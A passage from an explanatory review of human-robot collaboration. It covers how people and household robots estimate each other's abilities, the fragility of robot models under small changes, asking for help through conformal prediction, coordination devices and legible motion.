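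Ten participants regularly scanned their screens or looked up at the robot to avoid becoming absorbed in one thing. Six paused some tasks or robots, or slowed a robot down, when they couldn't keep up. An artist who worked beside a large milling robot ran it at a quarter of its normal speed when he felt he didn't know enough about what was going on. This gave him time to catch up, but the work took longer.

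This evidence is closer to the experience of people working with real robots than any of the simulations above, although some of the participants' robots were simulated too. But 14 of the 16 participants worked in robotics research or engineering, and none described a household robot. Interviews also miss some of the failures that matter most, because people can't report what they never noticed. This may be why nobody gave a specific example of excess awareness, since an operator paying too much attention may just feel that she is being careful. Senaratne and colleagues argue that their framework applies widely. Its main distinction, between what someone knows and what she needs to know, probably does apply widely, but the interviews can't show how often each gap would occur in a home.

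The interviews covered what people know about robots, but a robot can also lack the context it needs to understand people. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) describes a two-year observational study of people who worked with a remote exploration robot. The study found that the obstacles to users having an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions changed with the robot's level of autonomy.

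What people need to know may change as a robot becomes more autonomous. If scientists tell a rover exactly where to drive, they know why it has stopped beside a particular rock, but they may not know what lies just outside the photograph it sends back. If the rover chooses its own route, they also need to know what it was trying to do and why it turned away from the rock they wanted to study. Greater autonomy means they give fewer commands but have more of the rover's decisions to understand. Stubbs and colleagues likewise found that a highly autonomous robot made it harder for people to maintain a shared mental model.

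These misunderstandings affected the work. *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2006), an earlier report on the project, describes how the science team made mistakes both in commanding the rover and in interpreting its data. Unlike those scientists, someone in a kitchen can usually see the robot and its surroundings, but she too will have to work out more of its decisions as it becomes more autonomous.

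Giving people feedback on their plans can help. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tested software that stood in for the robot and commented on users' plans before the robot carried them out. Users performed better on an exploration task and formed more accurate mental models of what the robot could do.

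## What each partner can and cannot do

Partners who agree about everything on the kitchen counter can still plan badly if one is wrong about what the other can lift, reach or see. Because ability means reliability under present conditions, it is a matter of degree:

$$r = P(\text{success} \mid \text{task}, \text{conditions}).$$

"The robot can carry a tray" leaves out what is on the tray, what the floor is like and how often the tray arrives intact. How high that success rate, $r$, must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Delivering nine trays in ten intact may be good enough for plastic cups, but not for an heirloom teapot.

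A partner may be able to do a task but not be allowed or willing to do it, such as a robot without permission to open the front door or a person who doesn't want to wash up. People seem to take this difference into account when they judge robots. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), participants made simulated choices about handing control to a robot in unfamiliar situations. Their choices depended on what they thought the robot could do and intended to do, as well as on their overall trust in it.

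One success is weak evidence of ability. A robot that drops three trays in ten will still deliver the first one safely 70% of the time, and all of the first three about 34% of the time. To get good evidence that a robot is more than 90% reliable, someone would have to watch it make about 29 safe deliveries in a row, which few people would do before relying on it. A robot that was exactly 90% reliable would manage that streak less than 5% of the time.

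The human and the robot each estimate their own abilities and the other's, which makes four estimates. The table gives a made-up example of an error in each.

| | The person's estimate | The robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Of the person's abilities | She thinks she can carry a full tray, but her wrist is still weak from a fracture | It assumes she can reach the top shelf, but she needs a stool |
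| Of the robot's abilities | She thinks it can see the cup at the end of the counter, but the cup is outside its camera's view | It expects to hold a wet glass firmly, but it has only practised with dry ones |

Any one of these errors can make a plan fail, even if the other three estimates are right. It can also cause a disagreement if only one partner knows that a step's precondition is unmet.

### When it pays to hand over the tray

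Suppose that handing the robot a tray saves the person 2 minutes, and that a drop costs her 20 minutes of sweeping up and making more tea. If the robot delivers the tray safely with probability $r$, handing it over gains her on average

$$2 - 20(1-r) = 20r - 18 \text{ minutes},$$

which is positive only if $r$ is above 0.9. If she believes the robot is 95% reliable, she expects to gain 1 minute. If its true reliability is 70%, she loses 4 minutes on average each time. (Relying on a robot too much can also injure someone, which this calculation leaves out.)

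Underestimating the robot does less harm each time than overestimating it, but the mistake can last longer. If the human partner believes the robot is 80% reliable when it is 98% reliable, she carries the tray herself and misses a gain of 1.6 minutes. A few dropped trays would soon correct an overestimate, but while she does the carrying, she gets no evidence that the robot is better than she thinks.

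The calculation also assumes that she never drops a tray herself. If she delivers it safely with probability $h$, handing it over is worth $2 + 20(r - h)$ minutes. If her weak wrist lowers $h$ to 0.8, she should hand the tray to any robot that is more than 70% reliable. If she wrongly thinks her wrist has healed, she will turn down help she needs, even if she judges the robot perfectly.

### Why people misjudge robots

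In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) point out that most people have little experience of robots and often base their expectations on popular culture. They distinguish physical capability, such as doing the laundry, from social capability, such as understanding what someone is saying. From two user studies, one on a robot's speed and one on its speech, they identify two ways people can misjudge what a robot can do. People may fail to notice a real improvement, or they may notice it and also credit the robot with improvements that don't exist.

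Fluent speech might lead people to overestimate a robot's physical skill. Cha, Dragan and colleagues note in *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* that speech leads people to attribute human characteristics to a machine, and they hypothesise that it affects how capable a robot seems. Someone could easily assume, for example, that a robot that talks knowledgeably about oolong can also lift the lid off the pot. The studies cited here don't establish that people make this inference, but it would be unsafe with a robot that uses one model to talk and another to move its arm.

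There is better evidence that people generalise from one task to another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied people's trust in a Fetch robot doing household tasks and in a simulated self-driving car. They could predict fairly well how trust in one task would carry over to others. Models that treated trust as specific to each task also predicted it better than earlier models for new tasks and new people. Carrying trust over is reasonable if the robot's reliability carries over too, but it often doesn't.

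A robot with a head and two eyes may also lead people to assume it sees as they do. People can see across more than 180 degrees, while a robot's camera often covers less than 60. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot was tidying the middle of a table when someone asked it to pass a cup from the far end. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and wanted an explanation when it didn't simply hand it over.

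### Showing people what a robot can see

Wang and colleagues tested four ways to correct this assumption on Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot whose camera covers 54.4 degrees horizontally. Participants wore a headset that added virtual objects to their view of the robot. The first design deepened the robot's eye sockets so that they appeared to limit its view to 54.4 degrees. The second put small blocks beside its eyes, the third ran panels from the sides of its eyes down to the table, and the fourth put blocks on the table where its view ended.

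The 41 participants, all aged 18 to 30 and from one university, put together a model aeroplane. When they needed a part or tool, they asked the robot for it if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they were right. Everyone tried the robot with no display and with each of the two displays near its eyes, and then with one of the two displays that reached the table.

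| Display | Correct guesses | Seconds to decide | Confidence (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 | 5.7 | 24.2 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 | 5.3 | 22.7 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 22.8 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 | 5.9 | 20.4 |

About a third of people misjudged the bare robot's view, and blocks on the table almost eliminated the mistake. The percentages are less precise than they look, because they are consistent with one scored guess per person for each display, which would make the 95% 19 people out of 20 and the 81% 17 out of 21. The follow-up tests compared each display with random guessing rather than with the bare robot, so the results are strong evidence that people understood the eye sockets and the blocks on the table, but weaker evidence for ranking the displays.

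The displays had no clear effect on confidence or workload. People were wrong far more often with the bare robot than with the blocks on the table, but they were about as confident. The four people who misjudged the panels were the most confident, averaging 6.5 out of 7. Some had taken the panels for beams of light showing what the robot *could* see. The headset can't draw anything opaque, so objects behind a panel stayed visible and looked as though the beam was lighting them up. Asking people whether they understood the robot's limits would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

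The study didn't include a robot with a less human body, so it can't show that Pepper's face caused the errors. People might misjudge a camera on a pole just as badly.

### Showing reach and showing failure

A robot can also use its own movements to show people what it can do. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Show Me What You Can Do*, had a robot demonstrate its reach before a joint task. For every point $x$ on the table, the robot estimates the person's belief $b_t(x)$ that it can reach that point. After each demonstration it updates the estimate with

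$$b_{t+1}(x) \propto b_t(x)\, e^{-\gamma d(x)},$$

where $d(x)$ is the squared distance from $x$ to the nearest point on the gripper's path. The formula says that people expect a robot to be able to reach places close to where they have seen it go, and $\gamma$ sets how close. The robot then plans its next movement to pass through points that it can reach but the person probably thinks it can't, and to keep away from points where she overestimates it.

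The researchers recruited 202 people online to work with three simulated robots. After four demonstrations by a robot, participants marked the points they thought it could reach. The score was the number of points both marked and reachable, divided by the number that were marked, reachable, or both. If a robot can reach 10 points and someone marks 10, 8 of them correctly, the score is $8/12 \approx 0.67$. Scores were 65% higher with the planned demonstrations than with efficient movements that ignored the person's beliefs, and 32% higher than with a tour of randomly chosen reachable points.

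Participants then took turns with the robot to clear four objects, two of which it couldn't reach. The best plan was to take those two and leave the others for the robot. People who had seen the planned demonstrations did better than those who had seen the efficient movements, but not significantly better than those who had seen the tour. Knowing the robot's reach helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.20 between participants' scores on judging its reach and their results on the joint task.

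People were also poor judges of how well they understood the robot. Their agreement that it was "easy to tell" where its hand could reach correlated only weakly (0.11) with how accurately they could tell. For reliance, what people said and what they did were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

Demonstrations like these show where the gripper goes, and the person has to infer what the robot can't do from the places the gripper doesn't go. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) looks at what a robot should do when it finds that it can't complete a task. If it grips a cup that is too heavy and stops, an observer may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. The robot in the paper instead keeps its gripper on the cup and raises its elbow, as though straining to lift.

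The method takes the movement that the gripper would have made, from the point of failure $x_f$ to the target $x_d$, and gives it to the rest of the body. For each body part $b$ (elbow, shoulder and base), the planner looks for a motion in which

$$\text{displacement of } b \;\approx\; x_d - x_f,$$

while the gripper stays where it is. It favours large movements in the right direction, since an observer might miss a small one. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns at a moderate speed and does this three times, because people in two preliminary studies found that clearest.

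In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, pushing a shelf or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements and half saw the robot keep repeating the failed action. The new movements raised the share who picked the right goal from 60% to 95%. They helped most with pushing the shelf, because an arm reaching for a cup already suggests lifting. People who saw them also ranked the true cause of failure higher among five explanations, at an average position of 1.98 instead of 3.02. The wrong explanations included a flat battery and waiting for permission, so the movements helped people tell inability from other reasons for stopping.

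Participants rated the straining robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, though both robots had failed at the same task. The movements can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, but the person needs to help in either case. The movements also can't show that the robot has failed to grip or see something. The evidence comes from videos, with only 12 people for each combination of task and movement. Nobody had to act on what they understood.

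### Small changes that defeat a robot

A person who has watched a robot pick up a mug will probably expect it to pick up the same mug a little further along the counter. Research on general-purpose robot models shows that this expectation can be badly wrong. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available models that did well on a set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of them completed.

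| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 76.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 4.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 26.8 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 31.6 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Robot's starting posture | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 4.1 |

The first three models scored equally well under the original conditions, but those scores did not predict how well each would perform with a dimmer lamp or a rearranged table. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped when the lighting changed, because its close-up view varies less. Several models still worked well with extra objects on the table, but success fell sharply when the target had moved. Fei and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised where things were.

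The results for wording are harder to interpret, because a model can succeed on a rephrased instruction by ignoring it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and much worse only on long ones. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to reach for the original object. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained without instructions. Its success rate on 24 simulated kitchen tasks was 44.6%, against 47.8% for a model trained with instructions, because the scenes were so similar to those in training that the model could infer the task from the image alone.

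*RobustVLA* (2025) reports, on the contrary, that robot models are highly sensitive to synonyms, word order and extra words. The two findings come from different tests, and in LIBERO-Plus one model lost 14 points when instructions were reworded while another lost 50. Both findings may also result from a weak link between words and objects, which *RobustVLA* attributes to keyword matching. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found that models were poor at identifying objects unless the descriptions were among a few familiar ones. A correct movement therefore does not prove that the robot understood the instruction, because a robot that always fetches the blue mug will seem to understand until someone asks for the red one.

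Newer models have improved in some respects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the LIBERO-Plus tests on a model whose planner processes the wording of an instruction before it reaches the part that moves the arm. Rephrasing the instructions did not lower the model's score, and changing the lighting lowered it by only 1.6 points. But a new layout lowered it by 21.3 points, and moving the camera lowered it from 88.6% to 9.8%. Many developers still build on π0.5, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, and that model lost only 0.8 points when the lighting changed. In *X2Real* (2026), however, π0.5 and three other models all did worse under unfamiliar conditions than under familiar ones.

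A person would hardly notice some of these changes. She would expect trouble if she turned off the lights, but not if she knocked the robot's camera while dusting. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that studies usually find such models more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to starting positions than to lighting and background. *X2Real* also found that robots often get well into a long task without finishing it, so someone who sees the robot pick up the teapot without trouble may leave the room too soon. These figures come from simulation and don't show how often a particular robot would fail in a particular kitchen, but they are a good reason to test it again after a seemingly trivial change.

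### How a robot can estimate its own limits

A robot that could predict its own failures would spare the person some of this testing. One approach is SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). A language model estimates how likely each skill is to help carry out the instruction, and a separate function, learned from experience, estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two estimates and picks the skill with the highest result.

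Suppose the person asks for the teapot. "Lift the teapot" has a usefulness of 0.8 but only a 0.3 chance of success, because the handle faces the wall. "Fetch the tray" has a usefulness of 0.15 and a 0.9 chance of success. Multiplying usefulness by chance of success gives 0.24 for the teapot and 0.135 for the tray, so the robot tries to lift the teapot, although it expects to fail 70% of the time. This calculation ranks the options but doesn't determine whether the best one is good enough, so the robot also needs a minimum chance of success, like the 90% for the tray. The robot has learned to estimate its chance of success, and under new conditions those estimates may be wrong for the same reasons its movements may be.

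The robot could also ask for help when it can't choose one action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo that decides when to ask. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, a language model writes up to four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*.

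Suppose the designers want the right action to be among those the robot considers at least 85% of the time.

1. They collect 99 example requests and label the right action for each.
2. For each example, they compute a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores from low to high and take the 85th, because $(99+1) \times 0.85 = 85$. Say it is 0.8.
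4. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.
5. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.25, both remain options and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

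The method works because a new request of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has at least an 85% chance of being no higher than the 85th, and when it is, the right action stays in the set. This is true even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A worse model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. For a task with several steps, KnowNo uses the model's lowest confidence in any of the right steps, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

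Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it chose the right plan only 62% of the time. An arm sorting toy food met its target of 75%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method of choosing which options to keep led to more questions for the same success rate, but people who have to answer as often as KnowNo asks may still feel that the robot saves them little work.

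The guarantee depends on several conditions, and each can fail in a home:

- New requests must come from the same mix as the examples. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a house with a toddler.
- The robot must have the right objects in its description of the scene. If its camera misses the metal bowl, it sees nothing to ask about.
- The person must answer correctly.
- The arm must be able to carry out the plan. In the office kitchen, 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

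The last condition means that KnowNo mostly detects doubt about what the person wants, not about what the robot can physically do. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of requests were hard, a robot could be right on 95% of the easy ones and only 45% of the hard ones and still reach 85% overall. The hard requests could include those involving the microwave.

### What the robot assumes about the person

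Researchers judging a robot's abilities often take the person's abilities for granted. Gao and colleagues assume that the person can reach every object on the table, and Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers every question correctly. The robot in the office kitchen asked questions 67% of the time, and 87% of its plans were right. If a distracted person answered one question in ten incorrectly, the share of right plans could fall to about 80%.

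A robot could in principle model its human partner's abilities the way it models its own. The map that Gao and colleagues use for a robot's reach would work as well for hers, with each point marked by how likely she is to reach it without a stool. But the robot would have to treat her strength, reach, eyesight and attention differently because they change at different speeds. Her reach may stay the same for years, while her grip may be weaker for a month after an injury. She may be able to read the label on a jar only when she is wearing her glasses. Her attention can change between the robot's question and her answer, so the robot needs a fresh sign of it, such as a look or a reply, before it lets go of a full pot.

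A robot can't always find out what a person can do by watching her. If she never takes the big casserole dish down from the top shelf, it may be too high, too heavy or just too big for one person's dinner. She would welcome help if she can't reach or lift the dish, but if it's just too big, the robot would be getting down a dish she doesn't want.

Overestimating a person's abilities can cause an accident, as when a robot hands someone a pot that she can't hold. The harm from underestimating them is easier to overlook. Suppose an older man pours his own tea safely 98% of the time, but the robot, going by his age, estimates 80%. If a spill counts as 20 points of harm, the robot calculates an expected harm of 4 points from letting him pour, when the true figure is 0.4. If taking the kettle from him does 1 point of harm through lost independence, the robot should let him pour, but its low estimate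 makes it step in. A robot that gave no weight to his independence would step in however small the risk of a spill.

Once the robot does all the pouring, it never sees him succeed, so its estimate stays at 80%. He also gets no practice, so after a year or two the estimate may have become accurate. This case is invented and isn't a research finding, but a robot can easily guard against the problem. It can let him pour from a half-full kettle that has cooled a little, and watch how he does. It can also ask him whether he can manage, and should believe his answer unless a mistake would be serious.

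## Who does what, and when

A person and a robot who agree on everything else about making tea can still both reach for the kettle, or both wait, if it is equally good for either of them to pour.

Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. The table gives invented payoffs, which both partners share.

| | Robot takes the kettle | Robot leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the kettle | −20 (they collide) | 10 |
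| She leaves it | 10 | 0 (nobody pours) |

A pair of choices is an *equilibrium* if neither partner could do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which each partner makes a definite choice. In one she pours, and in the other the robot does. Both are worth 10, so comparing payoffs won't help either partner choose between them.

Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the robot takes the kettle with probability $q$. Taking it herself is worth $10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$ to her, and leaving it is worth $10q$. The two are equal when $q = 1/4$. If each partner takes the kettle a quarter of the time, neither can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. They collide in 1 attempt out of 16, both wait in 9, and succeed in only 6, for an average of 2.5 points instead of 10. A larger penalty for collisions makes them wait even more.

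The partners need something besides the payoffs to choose between the plans. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, describe four *coordination devices*, which they take from Clark:

- *Agreement*: she says "I'll pour" and the robot confirms.
- *Convention*: a rule from outside the task applies, such as that the host pours.
- *Precedent*: she poured the first pot this afternoon, so she pours the next.
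- *Salience*: the kettle's handle points towards her, which makes her taking it the obvious next move.

Klein and colleagues think that teams with long practice together rely mostly on salience because it needs little talk. A new robot can't rely on it. The robot may detect the handle without treating it as a sign of who should pour, and if it acts only on current camera images, it has no record of who poured the first pot. Until the person and the robot have worked together for a while, it is safer for them to agree in a few words.

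### What joint activity requires

Klein and colleagues extend Clark's account of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching. In their view, people take part in a joint activity when they intend to work together and what each does depends on the others. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together are only working in parallel.

Partners in a joint activity must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well, including how long they will take, and to redirect each other when conditions change. They also need enough common ground, and each must have agreed to help maintain it. Klein and colleagues call this usually unspoken agreement the *Basic Compact*. It also commits partners to set aside some of their own short-term goals and to warn the others before dropping out.

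They illustrate the compact with two drivers. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice's car. If Alice has agreed, she will slow down and avoid complicated shortcuts. But suppose a friend arranged it and Bob isn't sure she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him.

Machines can fail these requirements in ways that surprise even experts. In a flight simulator study that Klein and colleagues describe, 18 experienced pilots had programmed altitude limits for a landing when air traffic control changed the runway. The limits still applied, but the software deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't recover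 before the aircraft broke a limit.

A human co-pilot would have kept to the altitude limits without being told. The pilots could redirect the software with a new instruction, but doing so made it less predictable. Similarly, a person in a kitchen might tell a robot to carry the teapot slowly to the table, then ask it to go to the garden instead. If the new command replaces all of the old one, including the instruction to move slowly, the robot may set off at full speed.

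### Can a robot undertake anything?

A person who agrees to help gives others a reason to rely on her and owes them an explanation if she lets them down. Klein and colleagues concluded in 2004 that no machine that existed or was expected soon could enter fully into the Basic Compact. They thought future machines might take part as a young child does, understanding language literally and having little ability to anticipate. They also discussed William Clancey's stricter view that true collaboration requires a conscious being with projects of its own, so a machine can only be an "assistant".

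However, much of the compact concerns behaviour, which engineers can build into a robot. Some software agents have an explicit model of their shared commitments and a general rule that they must tell their teammates when they can no longer do their part. A household robot with this rule would tell its partner if its battery was too low to finish carrying the cups, and so would behave as if it had agreed to help.

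This resemblance may fail in situations that the designers didn't foresee. Someone who has agreed to help make tea will mention smoke coming from the toaster, even though it has nothing to do with tea. A robot will mention the smoke only if its rules or training lead it to. A robot that uses one of today's language models may well mention it, because these models are much less literal than the software of 2004. But a planner's promise to warn her is only useful if the part that moves the arm acts on it. The robot also can't answer for a broken promise as a person can, so she would have to complain to its owner or maker.

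Safe delivery of the tea depends on what the robot reliably does, not on whether it has really committed to anything. A researcher can test that behaviour by making a robot unable to finish a job and recording whether it gives a warning before it stops. Whether the robot has really committed still matters to its partner, because she may assume that a robot that keeps part of the compact will keep all of it, and so take its silence to mean that all is well.

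### Movements that reveal a goal

A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a movement. *Predictability* is how closely the movement matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. *Legibility* is how well it lets an observer infer the goal early.

Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If $C(\xi)$ is the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length, then

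$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C(\xi)),$$

and the cheapest path is the most predictable.

Legibility depends on what an observer would believe partway through the movement. Suppose the gripper started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to goal $G$. The probability that the observer gives to $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{S \to Q}) - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}.$$

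A goal is therefore likely if the path so far has been a sensible way to get there. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal at time $t$. Legibility is the weighted average of $p(t)$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int w(t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int w(t)\,dt}.$$

The weight $w(t)$ is larger near the start, because an early clue gives the observer more time to respond.

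Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. The person thinks that each is equally likely to be its goal, and both would cost the same to reach from the start. These terms cancel, as does the cost of the path so far, which leaves only the remaining costs. If a direct reach leaves a cost of 5.0 to the intended cup and 5.5 to the other, the probability of the intended cup is

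$$\frac{e^{-5.0}}{e^{-5.0} + e^{-5.5}} \approx 0.62.$$

If the arm instead swings out to the far side of the intended cup, it might leave costs of 5.2 and 7.2. The probability then rises to

$$\frac{e^{-5.2}}{e^{-5.2} + e^{-7.2}} \approx 0.88.$$

An exaggerated reach is longer than a direct one, so it is less predictable. Suppose the cost function assigns 10.0 to the direct reach and 10.8 to the exaggerated one. To someone who already knows which cup the robot is reaching for, the exaggerated path is only $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$ times as likely as the direct one. The robot should therefore reach straight for a cup the person has asked for, but exaggerate if it has chosen between two neighbouring cups itself. If the cups were at opposite ends of the counter, a direct reach would be clear enough.

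A still wider swing would often score higher in the model, which includes only these two cups as goals she might consider. A real person might decide that the robot was going for the sugar or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from what an observer would expect. In their studies with novices, exaggeration within this limit made movements significantly more legible. People found movements beyond the limit confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

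Most of this concerns observers, but Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people did with a robot. The results suggest that such motion improves performance, makes the collaboration more fluent, and increases people's trust and comfort.

### Sharing control of one arm

When a person and a robot move the same arm, they have to settle who is in control at every moment. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robotic arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants and helps her reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help looks the same for both. The user either keeps steering because she can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right object, or finds out too late that it hasn't.

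Their robot therefore uses legible motion to show what it has inferred about *her* goal. For each possible movement, it compares how likely someone would be to make it when heading for the inferred object with how likely they would be to make it when heading for the most easily confused alternative. The movement's legibility score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. A movement three times as likely for the tissue as for the cup scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The robot picks the movement with the best combination of legibility and progress.

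The arm then follows a weighted average of her command and the robot's:

$$a = \beta a_H + (1-\beta)a_R.$$

The operator's share of control, $\beta$, falls as the robot becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the object. Suppose it can range from 0.8 down to 0.2. With Liu and colleagues' example settings, the robot takes no extra control until it is 60% confident. At 90% confidence, with the arm a little under halfway across the workspace, the operator's share would be about 0.58. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

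Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a simulation and 15 people using a real arm. Compared with ordinary shared control, it significantly improved their understanding of what the robot believed and reduced their steering effort. When the robot is confident but wrong, its exaggerated movement should reveal the mistake sooner, but its larger share of control also makes the mistake harder for the person to correct.

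### Whether learned robots move legibly

Many robots now learn to move from demonstrations. One common method, a *diffusion policy*, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. The resulting movement reflects the range of paths in the training data, whether or not those paths are legible.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) compared a standard diffusion policy with two designed for legibility. A simulated arm had to reach one of two blocks. All three policies always succeeded, but on a measure of how well the arm's path kept clear of the other block, the standard policy scored 3.05 and 3.24 for the two targets, while the policies designed for legibility scored between 3.85 and 3.95.

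A robot that always exaggerates its motion wastes time when its goal is obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) built a policy, SCDP, that exaggerates only when another object lies within an ellipse around the route to the robot's target. They trained one add-on with the most legible fifth of their demonstrations and another with the most efficient fifth. The table gives average scores in simulation, scaled against the training data so that higher is better.

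| Policy | Separation, blocks easily confused | Efficiency, blocks easily confused | Separation, goal clear | Efficiency, goal clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| SCDP | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

SCDP gave up some efficiency to keep clear of the wrong block when the two blocks were easy to confuse, and was the most efficient policy when they weren't. It also ran on a real robot arm, but needed about five seconds of computing, a long delay if someone reaches for the same block in the meantime.

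Neither study had people watch the robots and guess their goals. A path gets a higher separation score for staying away from the other block, with no limit on exaggeration, so a wild swing could score well even if it confused people. The demonstrations were also computer-generated curves. These tests therefore show that engineers can make a learned policy separate its paths more clearly, but they don't show how legibly a VLA trained on human demonstrations would move around people.

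### Practising each other's part

Partners can also learn who does what by swapping roles, as many human teams do in training. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with 36 people and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed three screws and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one as soon as it was placed. The robot always started with a plan that clearly differed from the person's preference.

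One group practised by swapping roles with the robot in a virtual workspace. When the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what she would do next. When she drilled, it learned what she wanted the driller to do. The other group always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with the real robot.

| Measure | Swapped roles | Rated the robot |
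|---|---|---|
| Share of drilling actions that matched what the person wanted | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1–5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. The times come from only 20 participants, who all preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. Nikolaidis and Shah report that role swapping cut the person's waiting time by 41%, but their averages show a 29% reduction. The group that rated the robot waited 41% longer than the group that swapped roles. Some people waited because they didn't know what the robot would do, and others because it had learned the wrong plan.

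Nikolaidis and Shah also measured the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action with its *entropy rate*,

$$H = -\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s') \log T(s,\pi(s),s').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action in it, and $T$ is the estimated probability of each next state, which depends on what the person does. The uncertainty is 1 bit if she is equally likely to do either of two things, and about 0.47 bits if one of them has a 90% chance. Among the 28 people who didn't change their preferred plan, uncertainty fell significantly further with role swapping.

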